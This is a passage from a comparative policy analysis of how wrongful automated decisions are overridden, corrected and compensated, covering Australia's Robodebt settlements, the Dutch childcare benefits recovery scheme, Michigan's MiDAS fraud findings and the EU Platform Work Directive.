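| Ombudsman | Production of information | Changes to the scheme; a referral to the tribunal |
| Federal Court | A binding ruling on one debt; approval of a class action settlement | Nothing relevant here |
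| Royal Commission | Evidence from witnesses | 57 recommendations |
| Ministers | An end to averaging; cancellation of all the debts | Changes to the law, which need Parliament |

The mass reversal was also a government decision. According to a summary of the Commission's report, ministers decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. This covered people who had never complained, which no number of tribunal rulings could have done.

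### Refunds and the first settlement

In May 2020 the government said it would refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts, which 373,000 people had paid in whole or in part. The class action settlement in November added A$112 million, and the government dropped a further A$398 million in debts, according to nestegg's *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn*. The $1.2 billion in the headline is the sum of these three amounts. Only about 9% of it was compensation, and the rest was money the government had no right to take or demand.

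Later totals are higher. Carney puts refunds and cancelled debts at a combined A$1.751 billion, and counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, using figures from the Royal Commission. Beach's figure was 433,000 people, but the two counts presumably cover different sets of debts.

Most refunds arrived in late 2020. The A$112 million followed in September 2022, after the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS, says on its page *Robodebt class action settlement* that the amount was calculated much like the interest people could have earned on what they had paid. It averages less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people whose money the government had taken.

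That sum did not cover distress, illness or a lost tenancy. The lawyers had based the claim mainly on unjust enrichment, the principle that someone who gains money without a legal basis must give it back. They had also claimed negligence, which could have covered distress, but the court called that part "something of a distraction", according to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. People who had received a false debt but paid none of it got nothing from the A$112 million, because the government had gained nothing from them.

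### The second settlement

The Royal Commission could not award compensation, but its hearings produced the evidence for a second claim. Thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen became public. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to sue for misfeasance in public office, which, unlike a refund, requires proof that an official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of an act and the harm it would probably cause.

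The government settled before the appeal was heard. Attorney-General Rowland announced the terms in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* in September 2025, and Justice Beach approved them on 23 June 2026. In addition to earlier amounts, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the payment scheme.

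What claimants can receive depends on what the government did to them.

| What happened | Fixed payment | Individual assessment instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Debt came wholly from averaging, and the government collected some or all of it | A$1,750, no evidence needed | Yes |
| Averaged debt later recalculated, and the government had collected more than the new amount | A$1,750, no evidence needed | Yes |
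| Averaged debt, but the government collected nothing | A$1,000, with proof of loss | Yes |
| Averaged debt later recalculated, and the person owed at least what the government had collected | A$1,000, with proof of loss | Yes |
| Letter about a discrepancy, but the debt came from the person's own income details | None | No |
| Death of someone close to which a robodebt contributed, causing the claimant psychiatric illness | None | Required |

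Individual assessment can provide much more than the fixed payment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, up to A$20,000 for other non-financial harm, and financial losses and aggravated damages without a cap. Claimants need evidence, and one objected that this was unfair to people who had been too poor to see a doctor at the time. The fixed payment partly addresses this objection because most people from whom the government took money can get it without proving anything, but it is a small sum for somebody who became seriously ill.

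The two rounds of repayment also reached people differently. The government refunded debts from its own records without people having to come forward, but for the second settlement they had to register by May 2026. About 125,000 did, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), or at most 29% of the 433,000. Registration makes sense where the harm differs from person to person and no database records it, but the people Robodebt hurt most may well be among the least likely to answer an official letter about it.

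The litigation funder, Omni Bridgeway, receives A$35 million from the compensation. After that and smaller payments to the people who led the case, about A$440 million remains, roughly A$3,500 for each registered claimant. The funder had sought A$71 million and is appealing against the reduction (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

Gordon Legal, which administers the scheme, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some people will therefore be compensated more than ten years after they were given a false debt. In September 2026 Parliament passed the bill described in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), so that the government cannot take back part of the compensation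 by reducing people's benefits.

### Would the new tribunal have stopped it?

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT in October 2024. Its president can inform ministers, agencies and a revived Administrative Review Council of systemic problems that emerge from its cases. With this power in 2017, the AAT's president could have reported that members kept cancelling debts for the same reason, which would have been better than leaving the rulings in separate files.

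A letter from the tribunal's president probably would not have been enough. A minister and senior officials had learned of the legal problem in 2015 and gone ahead, and the letter would not have bound them. The council might have made more difference, since it is outside the departments and had no savings target to meet, but it can only advise.

Publication seems more promising. The Royal Commission recommended that the new tribunal publish first-level social security decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or affect policy. If Carney's first ruling had appeared online in March 2017, lawyers could have cited it in other appeals and looked for a client willing to go to the Federal Court. Amato's case took months, so a similar one might have ended the scheme in 2018. A court challenge still depends on somebody having the time and money to bring it. The Commission separately asked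 the government to consider the public value of legal aid when it next reviewed funding.

The new tribunal can also send a case of wider significance to a special panel, whose decision other members must take into account. This would have helped with the 114 decisions that accepted averaging. It is better than letting any single member halt a national scheme, since the members disagreed about averaging.

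The Commission did not recommend the most direct fix, which is to require an agency that loses on a point of law either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. Under that rule, DHS could not have accepted Carney's ruling for one person and ignored it for the rest. Agencies would appeal more often, and some recipients would face a longer fight over a small debt, but a time limit and payment of the recipient's legal costs would reduce the problem.

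### Would a stronger Ombudsman have stopped it?

The Royal Commission recommended that department heads and public servants have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. It also recommended giving the Ombudsman a further power to obtain information, modelled on the auditor-general's. Each department's legal division would oversee the department's responses to the Ombudsman, and the Ombudsman would keep a log of communications.

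These measures address what went wrong with the documents. An official who left out a legal opinion would have breached an explicit duty, and the department's lawyers, who knew the opinion existed, would have had to check the response. It is hard to imagine that Glenn's office would have avoided the question of legality in its report if it had had the 2014 advice. The scheme might then have ended in 2017.

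However, Glenn already had doubts and did not use the options he had. The Commission recommended that the Ombudsman keep the power to refer questions to the new tribunal, which preserves an option that went unused in 2017. None of these changes would make the Ombudsman's recommendations binding. A duty to refer legal doubts would have been more useful than another discretion to do so, although it would have to be limited to serious doubts to avoid swamping the tribunal.

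### Law on automated government decisions

The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under it, people would have a clear route to review, departments would explain in plain language how they use automation, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

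Critics understood the problem with averaging by the end of 2016 without access to the rules, though access would have exposed it quickly, because a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show the error. An audit body might have had more influence with the government than academics and welfare groups did. But the body as described could only monitor and audit, not suspend, so in early 2017 it would have been in much the same position as the Ombudsman.

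Australia has been slow to regulate automated decisions. Amendments to the Privacy Act passed in 2024 require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. Such a disclosure would have done little to help someone with a false debt of A$5,525. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for a legislated framework with mandatory transparency, safeguards and oversight in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

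Carney concludes that the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but neglected measures against systemic harm. He finds their potential to deal with such harm promising but untested, and argues that they do little about the imbalance of power between a government and the people whose payments it automates.

None of these reforms would let a reviewer reject a scheme like Robodebt if it were lawful. Every reviewer who rejected Robodebt did so because it was unlawful. DSS had told DHS in 2014 that the law would have to change. If ministers had persuaded Parliament to permit averaging, Carney would have had to apply the new law and Amato would probably have lost. The person in the example would still have received a bill for money they did not owe in any ordinary sense. Publishing the algorithm and auditing its effects before launch would matter more against a lawful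 scheme, because Parliament would at least know what it was approving.

In October 2026, the government resumed cancelling welfare payments as a penalty. Welfare groups had urged it not to because of unresolved legal concerns and inadequate safeguards, as reported in The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). The groups may be wrong about the law, but the government again went ahead before the doubts were settled. A person whose payment stops has to find rent while somebody reviews the decision.

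## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's fraud system: who can award compensation

Australians who had paid a robodebt mostly got the money back, but they needed a second lawsuit to claim for illness or distress. Authorities in the Netherlands and Michigan also wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of people, and refunds did not cover their other losses. Some Dutch parents had given up their jobs because they could no longer afford childcare, and some workers in Michigan had gone bankrupt. The Dutch government eventually set up a scheme that pays every recognised victim at least €30,000. In Michigan, victims could sue for damages only after a ruling from the state's highest court.

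### Software, rules and officials in the Netherlands

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit as an advance, and the tax authority's benefits office sets the final amount the following year. From 2013 the office used a risk-selection model to choose which applications its staff should check. For several years the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A high score exposed a parent to a check but did not take the benefit away.

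The harshest consequences came from the recovery rules. The office held that parents who could not prove they had paid all their childcare bills lost the whole year's benefit, and until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this. If a parent received €8,000 towards childcare costing €10,000 but could prove payments of only €9,800, the missing €200 meant they would owe the state the full €8,000.

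Officials could also do great damage without the model. In 2014 the office stopped the benefit of about 232 families who used the same childminding agency. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), a report for the National Ombudsman, describes the case. After a specialist fraud team analysed tip-offs about possible abuse, inspectors visited 20 childminders and looked through the agency's books. They found gaps in the records but reached no conclusion about any individual family. On 9 July officials nevertheless entered 1 September as the end date for all the families' benefits.

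The software then rejected any new application starting on 1 September, because it had recorded that day as the end date of the old benefit. According to the office, staff would have handled an application starting on 2 September by hand, but the office deliberately did not tell parents about this option.

### What the Ombudsman recommended in 2017

Dutch law required the office to take four steps in such cases: ask for documents, send a reminder if they did not arrive, suspend payment if it had a concrete reason for suspicion, and end the benefit only once it had established that the parent was not entitled to it. In 2014 the office ended the benefit first and asked for documents afterwards, skipping the reminder and the suspension. It told the Ombudsman's investigators that it had wanted to prevent parents from "creating" evidence. The investigators replied that forgery is a risk at every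 stage and does not justify skipping any of them.

Many parents could not pay the agency once their benefit was stopped, and the office then rejected their claims because they had not paid. It later reclaimed the benefit for the first eight months of 2014 in nearly every case, and in many cases for earlier years too.

The families filed 390 objections. The office missed the legal deadline in 41% of these, by an average of eighteen months. By November 2016 its own reviewers had decided 344 of the objections and upheld 51% of those. But a parent who won in 2016 could no longer get the benefit for the autumn of 2014.

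On 8 March 2017, the day of Carney's first ruling against Robodebt, the Council of State condemned the procedure in one family's case. The benefits office did more in response to this ruling than the Australian department did in response to Carney's. It stopped the practice and promised to reconsider the 2014 cases it had rejected on objection or appeal. It would not reopen the files of parents who had never objected or whose cases had already ended in a final decision.

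The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published the investigators' report in August 2017. It recommended that the office apologise to the parents and offer them a payment for what they had suffered, but did not name an amount. The Ombudsman thought that promising to do better in future was not enough. But van Zutphen, like the Australian Ombudsman, could only recommend these steps.

The tax authority was slow to act on the recommendation. Within a month, an official had written a memo for the state secretary, the junior minister in charge, on the legal consequences of apologising to citizens (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers*, 2017). The tax authority replied formally in November (Belastingdienst, *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"*, 2017). In April 2018 van Zutphen had to ask again about the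 apologies (Belastingdienst, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, 2018). Officials conceded that year that they should have established whether the families were entitled to the money before stopping it, according to a document on berthub.eu, which hosts copies of Dutch government papers. Van Zutphen later repeated the request on behalf of 235 families, after another of them had won at the Council of State, according to the tax publisher Nextens.

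Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, had also raised the alarm. Her job was to see that the benefits office kept to the law. Nextens describes a memo in which she listed the court's criticisms and identified unlawful steps in the process, but nobody acted on it. She had also advised compensating the parents, but had no power to pay them. Since December 2024 she has been the state secretary responsible for the recovery operation.

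The government began paying compensation to this group in December 2019, more than two years after the Ombudsman's report. Paying each of the 232 families a hypothetical €5,000 earlier would have cost €1.16 million, less than half of the €2.4 million a year that the office had wanted to protect by stopping the benefits. But even a binding order to pay would have covered only these families, not the thousands of other parents in trouble over the same benefit.

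### The €30,000 minimum

Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply to a new recovery organisation, the UHT, and about 69,600 did so. The UHT makes a quick first check, then a full assessment in which a caseworker reviews the records year by year and hears the parent's story. A parent can qualify if the benefits office acted with bias in their case. Signs of bias include stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, demanding far too many documents, and reducing or refusing the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

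Palmen (2026) reports in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* that the UHT had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by 31 December 2025. A formula sets each payment. A parent receives 25% of the amount lost as damages for financial harm, plus €500 for each half-year that the trouble lasted, up to the date of the UHT's own decision. The minimum total is €30,000.

About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000, according to official answers published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). The average was about €40,400, and 1,864 parents received more than €90,000. Parents receive the minimum when the formula produces a smaller amount. For example, a parent who wrongly lost €5,000 in September 2014 and received a decision in September 2025 would be due the €5,000 itself, €1,250 for financial harm and €11,000 for 22 half-years of trouble. These add up to €17,250,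 so the parent would receive €30,000 instead.

About 14,740 parents, a third of all those recognised, failed the quick check but qualified after the full assessment. The UHT attributes this to more time, more information and more opportunity for parents to give their account. This supports the Amsterdam judges' criticism of Uber for not hearing its drivers, though a looser standard of proof could have had the same effect.

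Several bodies check the UHT's work or deal with losses above the minimum, but few of them can bind it.

| Body | What it does | Is its answer binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UHT | Decides who is a victim and what to pay | Yes, unless an objection or a court changes it |
| Committee of Wise Persons | Reviews planned refusals | No, advice only |
| Objections advisory committee | Advises on parents' objections | No; the UHT can depart from it |
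| Committee for Actual Damage (CWS) | Has advised on losses above the standard payment | No, advice only |
| Foundation for Equal Recovery (SGH) | Hears the parent's story and works out the damage | Only once the parent and the state sign a settlement |
| Courts | Rule on appeals and on missed deadlines | Yes |

The Committee of Wise Persons disagreed with the UHT in just over 3% of cases in 2025, a figure as hard to interpret as a low override rate. Parents who objected did better, with the UHT upholding, at least in part, 37% of the objections that ended in a formal decision. It had received 19,903 objections by the end of 2025 and dealt with 11,200.

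### Losses above the minimum

For a parent who lost a house or a business, €30,000 may cover only a small part of the harm. A letter on berthub.eu about the families from the 2014 case mentions debts to the childminding agency, parents who had to resign, and families who ended up in debt counselling.

Parents who want more compensation now have two main routes, SGH and a government website called MijnHerstel. SGH, which Princess Laurentien founded, starts from the parent's story, while parents using MijnHerstel tick the kinds of harm they think they can claim for. Both use the same standard amounts. MijnHerstel can make an offer after about a month and SGH takes three times as long, yet four out of five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Many parents may prefer to tell a person what happened, and some may not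 want to deal with another government website.

A third route, individual damage calculation, opened in the summer of 2026 for parents whose losses exceed the standard amounts. It covers medical costs, lost income, the loss of a home or other property, business losses and high costs for replacement childcare. Parents who seek this higher award face a heavier burden of proof. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) explains that they must show it is plausible that they suffered a loss of that size and that the benefit trouble caused it. That can be very hard for someone who lost a job in 2015 and no longer has the letters.

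The new routes replace most of the CWS's work. The ministry said the CWS would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed further damage, and the ministry expected the total to reach about 26,000.

### Cost and delay

By the end of 2025, the UHT had paid out more than €1.7 billion under the €30,000 scheme and the full assessments. The whole recovery operation has a budget of about €11.3 billion, according to a copy of the government's answers on berthub.eu. That budget also covers debt relief, help from municipalities, payments to children and former partners, further damages and administration. By October 2026 it was heading towards €12 billion (NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*).

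The government wants to finish the financial part by the end of 2027 but expects to miss that date, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH) was completing about 300 cases a month in September and needed to complete at least 675. At 300 a month, it would finish 4,500 in the fifteen months to the end of 2027, but it had about 7,250 cases in June. SGH says its method costs more than planned, partly because the ministry demands so much documentary proof. The method was supposed to start from the parent's story, so these demands bring back some of the burden it was meant to remove.

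Courts have had trouble speeding up the recovery operation. A Dutch court used daily penalties to force Uber to disclose information, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that such penalties no longer worked as an incentive for the recovery operation. Penalties don't add trained caseworkers, and they go to the parents who sue rather than to those who have waited longest.

### Were 20,000 parents paid by mistake?

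In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and real victims had waited longer as a result. If the figure is right, nearly half of all recognised parents were wrongly recognised, and the minimum payments to them alone came to €600 million.

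Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. The dispute concerns parents whose benefit the office had stopped because they supposedly never answered its letters. The UHT recognised some of them as victims when the office could not show that it had written to them. Mailing records can show that a standard letter went out, but not how the parent responded, so in Palmen's view the records cannot prove that someone was not a victim. The only way to find out would be to redo the assessments, which she refuses to do because it would cause delay and leave parents uncertain again.

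Her argument gives good reason to doubt NRC's figure, but it doesn't support a low figure either. If no one can tell from the records who was a victim, the ministry does not know how many payments were mistaken. Letting parents keep the money still seems right, because the scandal began with officials reclaiming large sums from families over gaps in old paperwork, and reclaiming these payments would do much the same.

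### MiDAS: fraud findings without a human

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Until August 2015, the system could decide on its own that a claimant had committed fraud. It compared what claimants had told the agency with employers' reports. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks, which produced false mismatches, as Robodebt's averaging did.

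When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If a claimant didn't answer, the system treated the mismatch as fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times their value, so $2,000 in benefits could become a bill of $10,000. It collected by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

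When the agency later reviewed its own findings, it began with 22,427 cases decided without a human, and 93% of the fraud findings in them were wrong. By the time it finished in 2017, it had reversed 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. The cases that reached an employee may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not measure the effect of human involvement. But with 44% of their fraud findings wrong, employees were a weak safeguard.

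The review reversed fraud findings en masse, and the agency refunded about $21 million, but the refunds did not cover the harm people had suffered in the meantime. A worker who lost a quarter of each paycheck might fall behind on the mortgage and lose the house, and getting the wages back two years later would not restore it. A bankruptcy stays on a credit record for years. People whom an employer had turned away because of the fraud finding, but who had paid the agency nothing, had no refund to collect. The ordinary appeal process could correct a decision about benefits, but it offered no damages for these losses.

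### Bauserman and the right to sue

Grant Bauserman and others sued the agency in 2015 on behalf of everyone in the same position. They argued that it had seized their property without due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair notice and a chance to respond. The courts spent the first years of the case on filing deadlines. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court held that Bauserman and Teddy Broe had filed in time but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had not, as the Michigan Court of Appeals recounts.

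On 26 July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the state constitution itself gave workers falsely accused of unemployment fraud a claim for money. It was the first such ruling in the state's history, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). People whose constitutional rights the state violates can claim damages unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or another branch has provided a remedy that the court considers adequate. The state cannot plead governmental immunity, as the Institute for Justice's *Michigan* notes.

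Under the second exception, if Michigan's legislature had created a fund that paid for lost homes and wages, the court might have found it adequate and refused to award damages. A fund that only refunded money probably would not have been enough. The rule gives the state a reason to set up a decent compensation scheme before it faces a lawsuit.

The ruling does not help people outside Michigan. A few weeks earlier, in *Egbert v. Boule*, the US Supreme Court had nearly ended damages claims based directly on the federal constitution unless Congress has authorised them. Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains that the Court saw creating such a claim as a policy decision for the legislature. The Michigan majority, by contrast, saw remedying constitutional violations as a court's proper work. The majority's view is more persuasive when the wrongdoer is the state, since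 a legislature has little incentive to create claims against its own budget.

The lawsuit could have covered as many as 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022). No court determined how much each of them had lost. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the claims of people whose money it had taken after automated fraud findings. Split among 40,000 people, that would be $500 each before lawyers' fees. Each person would receive more if fewer people shared the fund, but $20 million was too little to replace many houses.

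### One claimant under three designs

A reviewer can recommend compensation, an administrative scheme can pay fixed sums, and a court can award compensation for proven losses. To compare them, suppose an agency wrongly charges a cleaner 5,000, in any currency. She sells her car to pay, can no longer get to her early shifts, and loses 8,000 in wages before she finds other work, so her total loss is 13,000.

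| What she gets | Amount | Compared with her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refund alone | 5,000 | 8,000 short |
| Refund plus a flat payment of 3,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 short |
| Dutch-style minimum of 30,000, refund included | 30,000 | 17,000 over |
| Full compensation for proven loss | 13,000 | Equal, before legal costs |

An ombudsman could recommend that the agency pay the cleaner the full 8,000 in lost wages. She would pay nothing for the recommendation and would not need strict proof. But if the agency declines, she gets only the refund. Payment can also be slow, and the Dutch families waited more than two years for it.

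The flat payment is quick because nobody has to ask about the car, but this also means that a neighbour who was charged 5,000 and lost nothing else gets as much as she does. The size of the payment is a political choice, and it can be too low or too high. Robodebt's second settlement offered most people a fixed A$1,750, while the Dutch minimum is far more than many parents with small debts could have lost.

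A court could award her everything, but she has to prove that she lost the job because of the charge. Suppose she has a 60% chance of proving it and spends 2,000 on the case whether she wins or not. On average the claim brings her 0.6 × 8,000 − 2,000 = 2,800, so a flat payment of 3,000 is slightly better, and it comes sooner. In general, if *p* is her chance of success, *L* her further loss and *c* the cost of the case, a flat payment *F* is better on average when *F* is greater than *pL* − *c*. If she had lost a home and 80,000, the claim would be worth 46,000 on average, far more than the flat payment.

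A scheme therefore does best to offer a flat sum first and let people with large losses claim the amount above it. The Dutch system works roughly this way, but its second stage is struggling because more than 20,000 people have entered it. Time limits for each body would not solve this without more staff, as the Dutch penalties show.

A court can force an agency to disclose documents, and an ombudsman can publish findings about how the harm happened. But a flat-rate scheme can pay thousands of people without anyone establishing what went wrong in their files, which is partly why the dispute about the 20,000 parents is so hard to settle.

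### Should a front-line reviewer be able to pay?

None of these designs lets the official who reverses the decision pay the cleaner for her lost shifts, even though that official has just read the file and may already have spoken to her. Dutch objection handlers have something close to this power. In the last four months of 2025, the UHT settled 780 objections to full assessments by agreement, usually after a conversation with the parent. It trained its staff in such conversations. It also drew up clearer limits on what they could agree to, and these took effect in early 2026.

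The most obvious objection is cost, because small payments add up and news of them attracts more claims. A cap makes the cost predictable. If reviewers reverse 2,000 decisions a year and can pay up to 1,000 each time, the agency risks at most 2 million. That cap would cover only an eighth of the cleaner's lost wages, so the reviewer would also need a duty to pass larger claims to somebody who can decide them. The Dutch scheme had no modest limit at the first stage. With at least €30,000 on offer, the UHT had to examine tens of thousands of applications, and it declined to recognise more than a third of the applicants.

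Reviewers may also award different sums for the same harm. The families' lawyer in the 2014 case complained that the benefits office decided identical objections differently, and money would make such differences more visible. The UHT had this problem when its mediators began including further damages in some settlements. It has since made those damages available only through SGH and MijnHerstel, so that it can apply the standard amounts uniformly. A published scale, such as a fixed sum for each month without income, would limit the variation while leaving the decision with the reviewer. But it would ignore some real differences between people, which is tolerable for small sums and much less so for the loss of a home.

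The conflict of interest is harder to deal with. When a reviewer who works for the agency awards compensation, they spend the agency's money and admit its fault. The tax authority's memo about the consequences of apologising suggests how seriously an organisation can take such an admission. If each payment comes out of the reviewer's own department's budget, the reviewer may even hesitate to reverse a wrong decision, which would leave the cleaner worse off than if the reviewer had no power to pay. Paying from a central fund would remove much of that pressure.

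An appeal to an outside body would correct payments that are too low but not those that are too high, because nobody appeals against being paid too much. A reviewer with a deadline and many cases waiting can overpay as easily as underpay, since a settlement closes the file. The agency would therefore have to check a random sample of payments as well as refusals, early enough to change the guidance before it has paid thousands of people.

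With these limits, the official who reverses the cleaner's charge could refund the 5,000, pay her 1,000 that week based on a payslip, and send the claim for the other 7,000 to a tribunal. She would still have lost her car, but she could put the first 6,000 towards another one while she waits for the tribunal.

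## The EU Platform Work Directive: override, correction, compensation and system change in one law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, has rules for reversing wrong decisions, compensating for the harm they cause and repairing the software. In the Netherlands and Michigan, no single official could do all three after a wrong charge. The directive covers people who work through apps such as Uber, Bolt and Deliveroo. It gives the platform's overseers authority to override the software, but makes the platform responsible for correcting decisions, offering compensation and changing the system.

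A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, in this case by 2 December 2026. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

The Directive applies both to decisions made by software and to decisions that software only supports. If an employee wrongly closes a courier's account after a proper check, the courier therefore has no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, but can still demand an explanation and, in most cases, a review.

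### What an overseer can do

Article 10 requires platforms to oversee how individual decisions affect workers and to provide enough staff to do so. These staff must have the competence, training and authority the job requires, "including for overriding automated decisions". The AI Act also requires overseers to have authority but does not specify what for.

Suppose a delivery app's software wrongly records a courier's 40-minute wait at a restaurant as a refusal to deliver and cuts €60 from her pay. An overseer who notices before payday can override the deduction. After payday, the overseer can probably still return the €60 on their own authority, since their job includes examining the effects of past decisions. This is less certain because Article 10 does not mention reversing a decision that has already taken effect.

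A manager might then restore the deduction, because Article 10 does not make the overseer's decision final. But member states must protect overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. The European Data Protection Supervisor only recommended such protection, and California's appeal rules lack it. The protection might have reassured the Polish job centre staff who feared trouble over their corrections, although having to justify each correction does not clearly count as "adverse treatment".

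Overseers may find the protection hard to use. If a courier loses her account after complaining and shows facts that suggest retaliation, Article 23 requires the platform, in most courts, to prove that it had another reason. But Article 23 covers people who work through the platform, and an overseer in its office normally does not. An overseer who misses a promotion after overruling the software may therefore have to prove that one led to the other, unless national law makes this easier. Platforms can also hire overseers through a contractor outside the EU, where a European ban on dismissing them may do little to protect them.

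Article 10 gives the overseer no explicit authority to suspend the software, search for other couriers with the same deduction or compensate anyone. But if oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed a worker's rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, including modifying or discontinuing the system "if appropriate". The platform first decides what is appropriate, and a court or regulator can disagree later. The platform has this duty even if another company runs the software, whereas the AI Act divides responsibility between provider and deployer.

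### Only a person may suspend an account

Under Article 10(5), a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. It would prohibit software from suspending drivers by itself, the practice for which the Dutch authority fined Uber.

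The word "restrict" could make the rule very broad, because the Directive's preamble defines it as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 case in which a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled against Deliveroo's shift allocation system. The system reduced workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. On a wide reading of Article 10(5), a person would now have to approve every such reduction. This is hardly practical when a system ranks thousands of couriers each day, so courts will probably have to decide how severe a reduction must be to count as a restriction.

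Article 10(5) also does not describe how the human should decide. If software flags 600 accounts a day as suspicious, checking each one for ten minutes takes 100 hours, or about 13 full-time staff. Checking each one for 30 seconds takes five hours, which one person can manage. A platform that chose the 30-second checks could still say that a human had taken each decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument when it called the work of Uber's team in Krakow symbolic, and a court could read the same standard into Article 10(5).

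### Explanation, review and correction

Article 11 first gives workers the right to an explanation, oral or written, of any decision that an automated system took or supported. They can also discuss the decision with a contact person, who must have the authority to clarify the facts and reasons behind it but need not have the authority to change it. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

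The worker can then request a review. The platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. Article 11 does not specify who carries out the review, so the person who approved a suspension could also review it. It also does not extend the protection from reprisal to contact persons or reviewers who are not also overseers.

If the decision infringes the worker's rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to rectify it, which for the courier means returning the €60. If the platform cannot rectify the decision, it must offer adequate compensation. In either case, it must take steps to prevent similar decisions, again including changing or withdrawing the system where appropriate.

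Article 11(3) requires a platform to correct a decision only if it "infringes" a person's rights. The preamble gives labour rights, protection from discrimination and data protection as examples. Refusing to pay for completed work presumably infringes a right, but a mistaken but lawful judgement, such as ranking a reliable courier slightly too low, may not. In that case, the courier would get a reasoned reply but could not use Article 11(3) to demand a correction.

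Correction and compensation can overlap when a platform suspends a worker's account. If a courier who earns €90 a day loses her account for six days, the platform can restore the account but not the lost workdays. It might argue that restoring the account is rectification, so it owes her nothing under Article 11(3). The better reading is that rectification was only partly possible, so the platform should offer her the €540 in lost earnings, perhaps minus expenses she saved. If it refuses, Article 18 gives her access to impartial dispute resolution and a right to compensation for infringements of the Directive. She may also have a claim under Article 82 of the GDPR.

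Suppose the same fault took €60 from each of 300 couriers and only one complained. Article 11 does not require the platform to search for the other 299, but the duty to rectify does not depend on a request. On a plain reading, the platform therefore owes a correction to every courier whose rights it infringed, which here totals €18,000. This is the closest the Directive comes to mass reversal. A platform would find it hard to defend repairing the software and paying only the courier who complained, at least once it knows that the fault affected others.

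| Power or duty | Who has it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Override an automated decision | Overseer | Whether a manager can restore the software's answer |
| Suspend, restrict or close an account | A human being | How carefully that person must check |
| Explain a decision | Contact person | Whether the contact person can change it |
| Review a decision and reply | Platform | Who reviews it, and with what authority |
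| Correct a decision that infringes rights | Platform | Whether it must look for similar cases |
| Offer compensation if correction is impossible | Platform | How much is "adequate" |
| Modify or discontinue the system | Platform | When this is "appropriate" |

A platform can delegate its own duties to the reviewer, and a sensible one might let reviewers return small sums immediately. The Directive does not require this, so a reviewer who thinks the courier deserves €540 may still have to persuade someone in the finance department to pay it.

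### A reply due ten days after the correction

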